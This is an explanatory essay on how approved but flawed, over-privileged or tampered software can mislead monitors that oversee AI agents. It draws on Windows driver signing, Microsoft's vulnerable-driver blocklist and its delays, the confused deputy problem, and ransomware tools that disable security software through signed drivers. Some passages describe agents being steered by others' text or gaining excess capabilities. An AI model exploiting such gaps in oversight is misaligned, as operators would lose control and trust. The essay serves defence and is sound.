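# Trusted but vulnerable software in the oversight of AI agents

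## What it means to trust a component

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools and running software. The organisation that operates the agent usually decides in advance which software it may use, and oversight then tends to focus on anything outside that list. But approved software has flaws too, so an overseer who gives it little scrutiny can miss harm involving it. Computer security has dealt with versions of this problem since the 1970s.

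Suppose a company has an agent maintain its servers and lets it run the usual backup program. The IT department chose that program two years ago because the vendor had a good reputation and the test restores worked. Now a researcher publishes a flaw that, under certain conditions, makes the program overwrite files it should never touch. That night the agent starts the backup as usual, and the log records an approved agent running an approved program, just as it did the night before.

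When the IT department approved the program, it was deciding whether the company should use it. Whoever monitors the agent has to decide whether running this version now, with these inputs, will do damage. The earlier approval is almost no help with that decision, because it was given before the flaw was discovered, by people who weren't thinking about an agent. The example is plausible, since Microsoft has blocked a flawed driver that backup software relied on.

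The watcher in this example is a monitor, meaning a person, program or model that reviews an agent's actions and can flag or stop them. The backup program is an approved component, which is any tool, library, driver or permission that the operator has allowed an agent or system to use. Calling a permission a component stretches the word a little, but a permission can be too broad just as a program can be faulty, and operators often approve both in one step. Monitoring is part of AI control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it when it acts in unwanted ways.

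A backup program may also include a driver, software that lets the operating system work with a device, often with the system's highest privileges. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls everything else that runs, so a fault there can undo protections that hold elsewhere. Operators and software makers can limit the danger in several ways. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing who vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since. A blocklist stops listed software from running, while an allowlist permits only listed software to run. The operator can also put the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and programs it can reach. Sandboxes make agents easier to oversee, but Bengio and colleagues point out that they do not suit every application in which a system must act directly on the world.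 Backup is a difficult case because the agent needs access to the files it backs up.

### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers call a component "trusted" when others rely on it, so that its failure can break security. This makes the term closer to a warning than to the compliment it is in everyday speech. A component is "trustworthy" when somebody has evidence that it deserves that reliance. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, defines trust as a belief that an entity meets certain expectations, which people can hold "whether the entity is trustworthy or not". Users also sometimes refuse to rely on a system that would have served them well.

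According to NIST, a component is trustworthy to the degree that someone can demonstrate it behaves according to its stated requirements. The handbook quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann, who held that measures of trustworthiness are meaningful only if the requirements are sufficiently complete and well defined, and if someone can evaluate them accurately. The requirements for a backup program probably cover speed and correct restoration. They are less likely to cover an agent that calls the program four hundred times in a night with file names the agent composed. A vendor could therefore show that the program meets every stated requirement without showing how it behaves under that kind of use.

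*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes authorising from certifying. To authorise is to grant a user or program access to certain information, while to certify is to check that a protection mechanism is accurate, correct and complete. An operator who approves a component for an agent has authorised it, but everyone downstream, including the monitor, can easily treat it as certified. Strictly, the paper applies certifying only to protection mechanisms, and a backup program is not one, but that distinction offers little reassurance when the program's failure can break security.

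A control in NIST's security catalogue, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-8(9) Trusted Components*, sets a sensible rule that a component should be at least as trustworthy as the security dependencies it supports. The same entry notes that applying this rule requires measuring trust and trustworthiness on one scale, which few operators can do. They know roughly how much depends on their backup program, but they can judge its trustworthiness only by the vendor's reputation and the lack of bad news so far. The rule is still useful for setting priorities. A kernel driver should get closer scrutiny than a tool that formats dates, even if both came from the same vendor and passed the same review.

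### Flawed, over-privileged and altered components

Approval can mislead a monitor in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

A flawed component contains a mistake that usually nobody intended and nobody knew about when the operator approved the component. NIST describes a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or that something can trigger. Triggering matters for agents because an agent with no harmful aim can hit the fault with an unlucky input. Once the fault is public, the maker can fix it and operators can block the old version. A vulnerability still unknown to the maker is called a "zero-day" because the maker has had zero days to repair it. Updates and blocklists don't help against a zero-day, since both require someone to know what to fix or block.

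An over-privileged component works as designed but has more power than the task needs. For example, a backup program might be able to read and write every file on the server when the agent's job is to copy one folder. The program has no flaw to find or repair, so the operator has to limit what it can access. Agents can also have more power than their tasks need. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international survey of AI safety research and of practice in managing agents, lists acquiring or exercising capabilities beyond what the task requires among the hazards of agents.

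An altered component is one that an outsider has changed, either on the operator's machine or on its way from the maker. NIST calls this tampering, which it defines as an intentional but unauthorised act that modifies a system, its parts, its intended behaviour or its data. The people who approved the component may have judged it correctly, but the software now running under its name is not what they approved. Signatures exist mainly to expose this kind of change, but they can only reveal changes made after signing.

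Lists of software weaknesses often group flawed components with ones that have been tampered with. *Reliance on Insufficiently Trustworthy Component*, the security company Backslash's copy of an entry in a public catalogue of such weaknesses, puts vulnerabilities that can't be patched fast enough under the same heading as hidden malware. This grouping is reasonable for a buyer comparing suppliers, because either problem is a reason to choose another supplier. But it hides a conflict for someone running an agent. Installing every update as soon as it is released is the best way to fix a flawed component, but also the quickest way to install one that has been tampered with.

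One component can have more than one of these defects, and they make each other worse. A flaw that is only a nuisance in a program limited to a single folder may cause a company to lose its records if the program can access the whole server.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

The two principles that bear most directly on approved components come from the same 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), an article on the paper's history, Saltzer had published five design principles in 1974, drawn from his experience with Multics, an early multi-user computer system whose builders took security seriously. He and Schroeder then expanded his 1974 article into a tutorial with eight principles. They observed that no complete method existed for keeping flaws out of large general-purpose systems, and offered the principles as what experience had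 taught in the meantime. The principles are rules for building with parts that may be faulty, so they carry over easily to approved components.

Least privilege is the principle that each component gets only the access its task requires. It limits the harm a flaw can do, though it does not make flaws less likely. Nobody has to know what the flaw is in advance, so least privilege offers some protection even against a zero-day. It also offers some protection against an altered component, because whoever changed the program gains only the program's own access. However, a program that backs up a whole server must be able to read the whole server, so even its minimum privileges are broad.

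Least privilege is harder to apply to agents because their tasks change from hour to hour. If an operator sets permissions once, to cover the most demanding task the agent will ever do, the agent will have more access than it needs for its ordinary tasks. Singapore AISI therefore asks that an agent's permissions follow its current task, and that any wider access be explicitly authorised rather than inherited from broad permissions set at deployment.

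Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a later commentary, describes this as the core of access control today. Each time the backup program opens a file, the system must check that the program is allowed to open it. The principle forbids checking the program only once, when it starts, and then allowing whatever it does. Yet many people understand approval this way, and assume that approving a component also approves its actions.

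Complete mediation has two weaknesses as a guide for monitors. First, a machine can compare each access with a list of permitted ones at tolerable speed, but a person cannot, as operators soon find when they put an approval prompt in front of every agent action. Second, it checks only for authority. If the backup program has authority over the payroll file, its request to overwrite that file passes, regardless of who originated the request or why.

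### The confused deputy

A clerk keeps the key to an office's records room because filing is her job. A visitor gives her a folder and asks her to replace the contents of a certain drawer with it. She has done similar favours for visitors all week, so she does it. The drawer held the payroll records, which the visitor had no right to touch. The clerk is honest, the lock works, and nobody forged a pass. A guard at the door would have seen an employee with a key entering a room she was allowed to use.

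Hardy named this pattern in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), where someone who lacks authority gets a program to use its own authority on his behalf. His example, which he calls nearly true, came from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers gave their compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, permission to write to a system directory so that it could record statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's optional debugging output, and one named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

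The obvious repairs do not work well. Hardy considers having the compiler refuse requests to write to that directory, but finds that some would be legitimate and that the directory did not yet have its name when the programmers wrote the code. A rule protecting only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The problem arose because the compiler had two authorities, one from its own licence and one from the customer who ran it, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file.

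Hardy also explains when the error arose, which matters to anyone who approves software. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the licence, without changing a line of code. A review before that day would have found nothing wrong, and a review afterwards would have had to consider every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The over-privileged compiler did serious damage even though it had no flaw in the ordinary sense and nobody had tampered with it.

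Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply one for the file that would receive the debugging output. Tymshare first tried a less drastic fix, a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy was senior architect at a company whose operating system was built on capabilities, so his praise for their speed and economy deserves some discount. The underlying distinction between capabilities and access control has held up better. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different, and gave the first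 formal definition of what it means for a program in a programming language to be free from confused deputy attacks.

AI agents are natural deputies because they hold the operator's permissions and take in text from people who lack them. Six national cyber security agencies jointly wrote *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) for organisations that deploy agents. TechInformed reports that the guidance includes a confused deputy scenario and warns that over-privileged agents can amplify a single compromise. The tools an agent calls can also be deputies, with the agent making the request. In either case, the monitor needs to know on whose behalf the component is acting. Most logs record that the component had the authority to act, but not whom it was acting for.

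### Why so much of the evidence comes from Windows drivers

Most approvals leave little trace. When a developer adds a library to a project, or a manager agrees in a meeting that the agent may use the calendar, there may be no record of the decision, or of anyone later changing their mind. Singapore AISI describes the governance of agents as a nascent field, with little agreement yet among developers and countries. Anyone studying how approval fails in practice has to rely on cases where people kept records.

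Windows drivers are the best place to study trust in a component. They need formal approval, since Windows normally requires a signature before it loads a driver into the kernel. Microsoft also publishes a list of drivers from which that trust has been withdrawn and which Windows should block, so others can compare when a flaw became public with when the driver was blocked. Security researchers have counted cases in which criminals misused drivers with valid signatures. No comparable records cover the tools and permissions that operators give to AI agents.

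Those criminals were human, so the driver evidence applies to agents only by analogy. A signed driver's flaw is there whoever loads it, and the time Microsoft takes to block the driver does not depend on who might misuse it meanwhile, so evidence on both points transfers well. Evidence of how often misuse happens is less applicable because criminals want to do harm and pick a driver for the purpose, usually after breaking in from outside. An agent is already inside with the operator's permission, and may trigger a flaw by accident or because someone else's text steered it there. A count of ransomware gangs using signed drivers is therefore not an estimate of how often agents will cause trouble through approved tools.

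The likely damage also differs between drivers and agent tools. Most of the software an agent uses runs outside the kernel with fewer privileges than a driver, so the worst driver cases probably overstate what a faulty tool could do. But an operator may run hundreds of copies of one agent with the same approved tools, and every copy could then exploit the same flaw.

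## What a driver's signature proves and what it leaves open

Suppose the backup program installs its own driver. On a current Windows machine, that driver has normally come through the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program, Microsoft's certification scheme for drivers. The publisher proves its identity, tests the driver and submits it. Microsoft scans the submission and signs it, and Windows checks the signature before loading the driver into the kernel. Someone who reads "signed by Microsoft" in a log may conclude much more than these steps establish.

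### The publisher's identity

To register, a publisher needs a certificate, a file that ties a cryptographic key to a named organisation. Microsoft requires an "extended validation" certificate, which an outside company called a certificate authority issues after verifying the buyer's contact information. Microsoft lists six authorities that sell these certificates. The certificate must be valid on the day the publisher submits a driver.

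Microsoft has also begun to check individuals. In *Action Required*, a notice to hardware partners, NatachaC (2025) announced that from 16 October 2025 any partner who had not completed verification since April 2024 would have to do so. The name on a government-issued ID must match that of the account's primary contact, and Microsoft suspends partners who do not finish within 30 days.

Some honest publishers lost access to their accounts. In a reply to the notice, one developer said they had found their account locked in January 2026, when they had drivers to sign, and needed five days to get back in. Windows Central's *Microsoft responds to developer backlash after account termination* reports that Microsoft denied blocking partners on purpose, but later added a fast-track process for restoring suspended accounts. Such delays also harm security, because a publisher who is locked out cannot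 get a repaired driver signed.

The identity check gives Microsoft someone to hold responsible and makes it harder to register under an invented name. It provides no evidence about the quality of the code, since a well-known company with a verified contact can still ship a carelessly written driver.

### Scans and tests

The next step does examine the driver itself. The programme scans every submission for malware and requires results from the Hardware Lab Kit, a set of tests that Microsoft supplies, according to *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog for IT professionals. The publisher runs these tests and submits the results with the driver (Microsoft, *The Windows Driver Policy*). Microsoft probably relies on automated scans and publishers' own test runs because there are so many drivers. *Raising the bar together. Introducing the Driver Quality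 Initiative at WinHEC 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) reports tens of thousands of active driver families from thousands of partners.

A malware scan looks for software written to do harm, so it will usually miss an honest programmer's mistake. The lab tests are broader, and Microsoft's *Driver signing offerings* lists requirements including reliability, security, power efficiency, serviceability and performance. Passing them shows that a driver installs properly and works with the rest of the system under the test conditions. The driver may still fail on an input that no test included, and security flaws often depend on inputs that nobody expected.

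Some certified drivers have security flaws. *Exploiting Vulnerable Drivers*, a personal blog post by ericlaw, who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, explains that Microsoft signs drivers only after verifying where they came from and running them through verification suites. It also describes legitimate drivers with bugs that let them corrupt memory or leak secret data.

Microsoft signs some drivers without any lab test results, under an arrangement called attestation signing. The publisher still needs an extended validation certificate. Microsoft's documentation says the signature indicates that Windows trusts the driver, but that "there are no assurances about compatibility or functionality". Microsoft now describes attestation as being for testing only and doesn't offer these drivers to ordinary customers through Windows Update. Windows 10 still loads them, but Windows Server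 has refused them since its 2016 version. If a monitor records only the signer's name, its records therefore don't show whether a driver on a Windows 10 machine went through the lab tests.

*WinHEC Driver Quality Initiative updates for Windows 11*, a 2026 Microsoft post reproduced on a Windows forum, reports that Microsoft's signing system now rejects submissions containing files already known to be problematic. Previously, Microsoft checked for these files later, when the publisher tried to distribute the driver.

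From March 2027, publishers submitting drivers for recent versions of Windows will also have to supply an inventory of every component inside the driver and a statement on whether any publicly known, open vulnerability affects it. *Windows 11 driver signing will require SBOMs and VEX statements*, another Microsoft notice copied to the same forum, attributes the change to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. The inventory should help when someone discovers a flaw in a library that many drivers share, because Microsoft and the publishers can look up which drivers contain it. The vulnerability statement is weaker evidence, because the publisher writes it and it can cover only what is known on the day of submission. Under the rule as announced, a missing or invalid statement is grounds for refusing a signature, but an open flaw that the publisher declares is not. Microsoft will not pass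 either document on to the people who install the driver, so an operator deciding whether an agent may use it will not have them.

### The signature and the check at loading

To sign a file, a program computes a digest, a short number derived from the file's entire contents. Changing even one character of the file produces a different digest. The program then encrypts the digest with the signer's private key to produce the signature. To check the signature, Windows recovers the original digest with the matching public key, computes a fresh digest from the file on disk, and compares the two. If they match, the file is the one the holder of the private key signed. Microsoft's *Time Stamping Authenticode Signatures*, which documents the signature format Windows uses, describes this as a guarantee of authorship and integrity.

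The calculation uses only the file and the keys, so the driver's behavior does not affect it. A signature therefore protects a flaw from alteration along with the rest of the file. If an administrator corrected the faulty instruction by hand, the digests would no longer match and Windows would reject the improved driver. The publisher has to issue the repair as a new file with a new signature. For drivers in general use, only Microsoft can supply that signature, and its *Deprecation of software publisher certificates and commercial release certificates* confirms that Microsoft must sign a production driver again each time the publisher rebuilds it.

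Until recently, Microsoft signed every file in a submitted driver package, including files that the driver's setup instructions never mentioned (Cymoki, *HDC is changing the policy on signing unreferenced files in driver packages*, February 2026). Under the new policy, Microsoft returns those extra files unsigned. A Microsoft signature on an older file therefore doesn't prove that the file was a working part of the driver that went through certification.

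The final check takes place on the user's machine. According to Microsoft's *Driver Signing*, 64-bit versions of Windows since Vista have required a kernel driver to be signed before they load it. At first, the publisher could sign the driver. According to Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy*, Windows 10 has, since version 1607, loaded new kernel drivers only if Microsoft has signed them, with some exceptions for older drivers.

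This check keeps out drivers that somebody altered after signing. But Windows performs it when the driver loads, and the signature does not limit what other programs can use the driver to do afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a separate check on each request those programs send. The driver's programmers decide whether to include such checks, and a driver that carries out privileged operations for any program that requests them is a confused deputy with access to the kernel.

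### When a flaw comes to light later

Microsoft signs a driver based on what its scanners and the publisher's tests can detect at the time. If a researcher finds a serious flaw two years later, the signature remains valid because neither the file nor the key has changed. A repaired version gets its own signature, but any surviving copies of the old one keep theirs.

A certificate authority can in principle withdraw a driver's signature by revoking the certificate behind it, but the same certificate may cover many drivers, most of which may be sound. In practice, Microsoft leaves the signature alone and deals with the particular file. It can add the driver to a blocklist, and it planned to start using Windows Update in September 2026 to return affected machines to an earlier version known to work. A monitor that checks only signatures will therefore get the same result before and after a flaw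 becomes public.

### The cross-signing programme

Many drivers on Windows machines never went through certification. In the early 2000s Microsoft introduced a programme called cross-signing, in which outside certificate authorities sold publishers certificates that the Windows kernel would accept, and the publishers signed their own drivers. Waxman writes that the authorities vetted their customers to varying degrees and that the programme offered "zero assurances around the security and compatibility of kernel code". Publishers also had to protect their own private keys. Some had their keys stolen, and anyone with a stolen key can sign a driver in that publisher's name.

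Waxman was announcing the end of the programme and so had good reason to describe it harshly. But the programme was Microsoft's own, and companies seldom understate the value of their past assurances.

Microsoft closed the programme in stages. From version 1607, Windows 10 required Microsoft's signature on new kernel drivers, with exceptions that a developer copied into *Kernel mode driver signing*, a thread on a forum for driver writers. A cross-signed driver could still load if the computer had been upgraded from an earlier version of Windows, if the owner had turned off Secure Boot (a setting that restricts what software a machine can start with), or if the publisher's certificate was issued before 29 July 2015. Microsoft deprecated the programme in 2021, and most of the cross-certificates expired that July. Publishers who still supported Windows 7 and 8 struggled to work out what they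 could do. One developer called the situation "an unholy mess" at the start of *What We Know About Cross-Signing for Down-Level Windows Versions As of Today* (2021), a summary of the rules.

All the certificates have now expired, but Waxman wrote in March 2026 that the Windows kernel still broadly trusted cross-signed drivers. The April 2026 update ended that trust by default, though only on recent versions of Windows and with an allowlist for reputable older drivers.

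Expiry had so little effect because it limits when a publisher can make new signatures but does not limit how long existing ones last. Existing signatures outlast the certificate because they are timestamped. After signing a file, the publisher sends the signature to a timestamp server run by a third party. The server adds the current time, signs the combination with its own key and sends it back, and the publisher's software attaches the result to the original signature. Like a notary, the server records the date without judging the contents. Years later, Windows can use the timestamp to check whether the publisher's certificate was valid at the time of signing, which does not change when the certificate expires. According to Microsoft's guidance on the old certificates, a driver with a timestamp from before the expiry date continues to work.

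A mistake by Microsoft shows a good reason for this design. In October 2012 the company discovered that some of its software lacked a properly formed timestamp, so the signatures would become invalid when the signing key expired, in some cases within months. Microsoft (2012) had to sign the affected files again, starting with four already released security updates, even though nothing was wrong with the code in those updates. Without timestamps, any old printer or laboratory instrument could lose its driver on a date set by a certificate authority's sales terms, and many of the makers no longer exist to sign a replacement.

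A certificate's expiry date is a poor guide to a driver's safety, because a flawed driver is just as dangerous before its publisher's certificate expires as after. The expiry of the cross-certificates stopped publishers from adding new drivers to the old stock, but it did not prompt anyone to examine the drivers already in circulation, which had received the least scrutiny.

Microsoft's documentation gave administrators conflicting information about whether Windows Server 2016 and later accept certain older cross-signed drivers. A table in *Driver signing offerings* shows that they do, but the text of the same page restricts those versions to drivers that Microsoft signed after lab tests.

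### ESET's count of tools that disable security software

Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them, and many first try to disable the security software that would stop them. In March 2026 the security company ESET published a survey of almost 90 tools in active use for this purpose. Of these, 54 rely on a total of 35 different vulnerable drivers, 15 are anti-rootkit programs or other freely available software, and 7 are scripts. ESET did not itemise the remaining tools, which number about a dozen.

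Signatures are most misleading for the drivers used by the 54 tools. ESET describes most of these drivers as legitimate software with flaws, so an identity check on their publishers would have found real companies, and a malware scan would have found nothing.

The gangs' use of the 15 anti-rootkit programs does not depend on a flaw, though ESET does not vouch for the code of all 15. A rootkit is malicious software that hides deep in the operating system. To find and remove one, an anti-rootkit program needs high privileges and usually a kernel driver, and a program powerful enough to remove a well-hidden rootkit can generally stop security software too. These programs are over-privileged components, and an operator might well approve one so that an agent can clean an infected server. Better testing would not catch this danger, and the vulnerability statements due in 2027 would not list it.

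Reducing the power of such software is more promising. Microsoft is encouraging publishers to move drivers out of the kernel, and in November 2026 it released Windows interfaces that let security products watch and block activity without their own kernel code. Microsoft's *What's next* lists eight products, including ESET's, that are due to adopt the interfaces between late 2026 and the first half of 2027. For now, the aim is to reduce these products' reliance on kernel drivers, and some will keep theirs.

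ESET's numbers give fair support for blocking flawed drivers. The company says there are thousands of legitimate vulnerable drivers, and the gangs' tools use 35 of them, which is less than 2 per cent even if "thousands" means only two thousand. A defender can make a difference without finding and blocking every flawed driver, and a short list of those already in criminal use would be a sensible place to start.

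It is less certain how much blocking the drivers would help. If every Windows machine refused all 35, the 54 tools would stop working in their present form, but the other 40 per cent or so of tools would be unaffected. The gangs would also adapt. ESET found the same tool appearing with different drivers over time, and one gang that had used at least nine. A gang that loses one driver can look for another among thousands of flawed ones, although finding a suitable replacement takes more skill than reusing one that others have tried. ESET still considers blocking necessary, but adds that a block takes effect late in an attack, when the intruder already has high privileges on the machine, and that blocking too broadly can break software a business depends on.

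ESET sells security products, so it benefits from advising customers to use several layers of protection besides blocking, but the evidence that gangs switch drivers supports that advice. A more serious limitation is that ESET sees only what its own products and investigations detect. The count leaves out tools that its products miss or that gangs use only against other companies' customers, so 35 is better read as a minimum. The survey also counts tools, not attacks. A tool that one gang tried once counts as much as one that turns up every week, so the totals do not show whether the abuse is spread evenly over the 35 drivers or mostly involves a handful. If a handful account for most of it, blocking those quickly could prevent far more attacks than their number suggests.

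## Blocklists and the delay before a known flaw is blocked

A driver's signature stays valid after a flaw comes to light, so Microsoft blocks known vulnerable drivers through its vulnerable driver blocklist. Windows checks this set of rules before it loads a driver into the kernel. Microsoft may list a driver for any of three reasons: it has a known flaw that an attacker could use to gain kernel privileges; it is malware or carries a certificate used to sign malware; or it is not malicious but gets around Windows' security model in a way that an attacker could use. The third reason lets Microsoft block some drivers that are over-privileged rather than flawed. Microsoft designed the list for other companies' drivers, so the absence of a Microsoft driver from the list is not evidence that it is safe.

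### From a report to an entry

A blocklist entry often starts with a report from outside Microsoft. Microsoft (2021) set up a reporting centre where anyone can upload a driver file with a few details and an email address. An automated system checks the file for dangerous behaviour, such as giving ordinary programs access to kernel memory, and flags suspicious drivers for analysts. If the analysts confirm a flaw, Microsoft works with the publisher on a fixed version, which the publisher distributes, typically through Windows Update. Microsoft blocks the old version only after affected devices have received the new one.

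Some delay is therefore deliberate. If Microsoft blocked a driver on the day it confirmed a flaw, every customer who depended on that driver would lose a working device or program before a replacement existed. But waiting for a replacement makes the block depend on the publisher. If the publisher is slow or has gone out of business, Microsoft must either stop its customers' devices or programs from working or leave the flawed driver usable.

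The process also depends on people sending reports. When the centre opened, Microsoft excluded it from its bug bounty, so researchers could not expect that scheme to pay them for flaws they reported there.

### The stages of the delay

Blocklist lag is the time between public disclosure of a flaw and the blocking of the flawed component:

*blocklist lag = blocking date − disclosure date*

The delay between disclosing a flaw and blocking it has four stages. First, the publisher needs time to release a fix. Microsoft then needs time to decide on a block, including any time it allows for customers to install the fix. Next, the new entry has to reach users' machines, and how long that takes depends on how often Microsoft updates the blocklist. Finally, each machine has to start enforcing the entry.

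Microsoft warns that a new blocklist policy does not stop a driver that is already running, so the machine has to restart before the block takes effect. A server that restarts once a quarter could keep running a blocked driver in its kernel for up to three months after the entry arrived.

Some machines never enforce the blocklist. It has been on by default since the 2022 release of Windows 11, but the owner can turn it off. On Windows 10, it works only if the machine runs in S mode, a restricted form of Windows, or uses memory integrity, a setting that protects the checks on kernel code from interference.

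Each stage of the delay has its own remedy. Updating the list more often shortens the delay in delivery, and restarting promptly shortens the delay in enforcement, but neither affects how long Microsoft takes to decide whether to block.

"Blocking date" can mean the day Microsoft releases a blocklist entry or the day a particular machine enforces it. The release date is easier to find, but it gives only the minimum delay for a machine that gets its list solely through Windows Update. The actual delay may be weeks or months longer.

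### A backup driver blocked after 917 days

Macrium, a maker of backup software, supplies a driver that mounts backup images, which means it lets users open a single file containing a copy of a disk as if it were another drive. On 10 October 2023 a flaw in the driver appeared in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *CVE-2023-43896* (2023), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.8 out of 10.

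Macrium fixed the flaw quickly. Its *CVE-2023-43896 Advisory* (2023) dates the fix to 9 October for the main paid editions, 11 October for the free edition and 16 October for Site Manager, a separate product. Windows began blocking the old versions of the driver on 14 April 2026, which was 917 days, or just over two and a half years, after the flaw was disclosed.

The publisher accounts for at most six of those days. Its first fix came out a day before disclosure, so somebody knew about the flaw earlier. MITRE's *CVE-2023-43896* (2023), the official catalogue record, shows that the number for this flaw was reserved on 25 September, 15 days before publication. The lag formula leaves out this period, when only a few people knew about the flaw.

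Microsoft took the other 911 days to decide on the block and deliver it. According to its documentation, Microsoft updates the list once or twice a year, so at least two updates should have gone out in that time. Most of the wait must therefore have come before Microsoft decided to include the driver in the list it sends to ordinary machines. Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* (2026) describes the block as routine hardening and gives no reason for the date. The company may have been waiting for customers to update, or it may not have examined the driver until late.

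Customers who installed Macrium's fix in 2023 repaired their own copy, but the old driver still had a valid signature. An intruder with enough access could bring that file to another machine and load it, a practice known as "bring your own vulnerable driver". Only blocking the old driver prevents this, and a block also protects people who have never bought the backup software.

The block caused trouble for customers who still used the old driver. According to Microsoft, their backup programs might fail to mount images, and browsing or restoring from an image might end in errors or timeouts. Full backups could still succeed, so if a company's agent ran the backup every night, the log would go on recording successes. The company might discover the problem only when somebody needed a file back. It would then have to update the software before it could mount the image.

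It was also hard to tell which failures the block had caused. Microsoft listed a timeout during backup creation as a possible symptom. Macrium was still investigating but did not believe its driver was related to the timeout, although the error had appeared with the same Windows update. Both explanations are plausible because a monthly update changes many things at once. Windows logs each blocked driver and the policy that blocked it, so an administrator or a monitor can distinguish a block from an ordinary fault.

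Many users probably did not know to look there. On 2 May, 18 days after the update, Brinkmann (2026) was still describing the disruption in *Windows 11 KB5083769 Update Blocking Macrium Reflect and Backup Apps*, and cited a support document that Microsoft had only recently revised. Microsoft kept the block in place and told customers to update their backup software.

### The 2022 lapse and the current schedule

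Delivery failed on a much larger scale before 2022. Microsoft claimed in 2020 that Windows Update delivered the blocklist to users' devices, and again described regular updates in its 2021 post. But Will Dormann, an analyst at the security company Analygence, checked a fully patched Windows 10 machine and found that its blocklist dated from 12 December 2019.

The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for THREE YEARS* explains that Microsoft kept updating the list it published online, but each machine went on using the list that had come with its version of Windows. Machines blocked the drivers on the 2019 list, but they could still load drivers that Microsoft had analysed and added to the online list over the following three years or so.

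An administrator had little chance of noticing that the blocklist was out of date. The machine had all its updates, the protection was on, and according to Microsoft's documentation, the company applied its block policy to such machines. To find the problem, the administrator would have had to check the date of the list itself.

Microsoft first updated its online documentation and added a download with instructions for applying the current list by hand, according to Jeffrey Sutherland, a program manager there. In the revised documentation, Microsoft promised to update the list only with each major release of Windows and occasionally in between. A spokesperson then acknowledged a "gap in synchronization across OS versions" and said Microsoft had corrected it, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft addresses outdated driver blocklist issue in October 2022 preview updates* (2022). Microsoft released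 the correction in an optional update that October. Its *KB5020779* (2022) confirms that installing the update gave older versions of Windows the same list as the newest one.

According to its documentation from late 2025, Microsoft still updates the list with major releases, typically once or twice a year. It also offers the newest list as an optional update and occasionally adds blocks through regular servicing. Windows Central's *My Windows 11 backup broke after KB5083769* (2026) reports that the backup driver's block arrived with the monthly security update of 14 April, which makes it one of these occasional additions. Microsoft can therefore deliver a block in a monthly update, but one example does not establish a monthly schedule. An operator should plan for one or two updates a year until Microsoft commits to a faster rate.

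If updates are evenly spaced and Microsoft's decisions fall at random between them, a new entry waits on average for half the interval. That is six months with one update a year, three months with two, and about two weeks with monthly updates. Moving from yearly to monthly updates would shorten the average wait substantially, but it could have taken at most about eleven months off the 917 days for the backup driver.

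### Why Microsoft holds some blocks back

Microsoft says it doesn't block every flawed driver it knows about. Blocking a driver can make a device or program malfunction and, in rare cases, crash Windows. The company therefore delays some blocks while its partners move their customers to repaired versions. Its downloadable blocklist is usually more complete than the one Windows Update delivers, and organisations that accept the risk can apply it themselves.

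*Microsoft Windows inconsistent driver blocking* (2025), a September advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, concludes that the blocklist and the Windows feature that enforces it "do not adequately block known-vulnerable drivers". Some entries on the online list had been missing from users' machines for longer than the monthly update cycle would suggest. CISA also warned that Windows might not enforce certain entries and that users could be confused about which drivers it was blocking. Microsoft replied that the list it delivers to users' machines is a smaller one, chosen for compatibility and meant for general users, and that the blocklist is intended for machines with memory integrity turned on.

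CISA rated both problems as low in severity, at 2.3 out of 10. That score assumes the attacker already has high privileges on the machine. Those privileges are hard for an outsider to get, but an operator may have given them to an agent so that it can maintain servers. The low score is therefore less reassuring for such an operator than for the owner of an ordinary office computer.

Applying the fuller list is also harder than it sounds. Dormann pointed out that many administrators may not know the tool for it, and The Stack adds that misconfiguring the tool can block every driver on the machine. Small organisations without a Windows specialist will mostly keep the default.

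The backup driver partly supports both positions. Two and a half years after the fix, Microsoft still expected enough disruption to publish a support notice, so a block in late 2023 would probably have broken many more systems. But the remaining customers had not updated despite the long wait. Waiting a few months gives attentive customers time to install a fix. After that, further delay mainly benefits customers who will not update until something stops working, and it leaves the old driver usable on everyone else's machines. By that reasoning, Microsoft is right to delay blocks, but 911 days was too long for a driver whose publisher had fixed it within a week of disclosure.

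Operators of AI agents can often block more than the default list does. Microsoft has to consider every combination of hardware and software that its customers might own, whereas a server set aside for an agent may have only a few third-party drivers, all of which the operator can identify. The operator can first apply the fuller list in audit mode, which logs what the list would block without blocking it. If the log shows that the list would block only an old backup driver, the operator can update the backup software and then enforce the list. Microsoft recommends auditing before enforcing, though it prefers allowlists where they are feasible.

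Microsoft also recommends a rule in its Defender security software that stops programs from saving a known vulnerable driver to disk. The rule does not stop a driver already on the machine from loading, so it cannot replace the blocklist.

### What a driver's absence from the list is worth

However quickly Microsoft updates the list, it cannot cover zero-days, and the lag formula leaves them out because they have no disclosure date. They are a practical concern, since a study at the 2026 NDSS security conference found previously unlisted vulnerable drivers.

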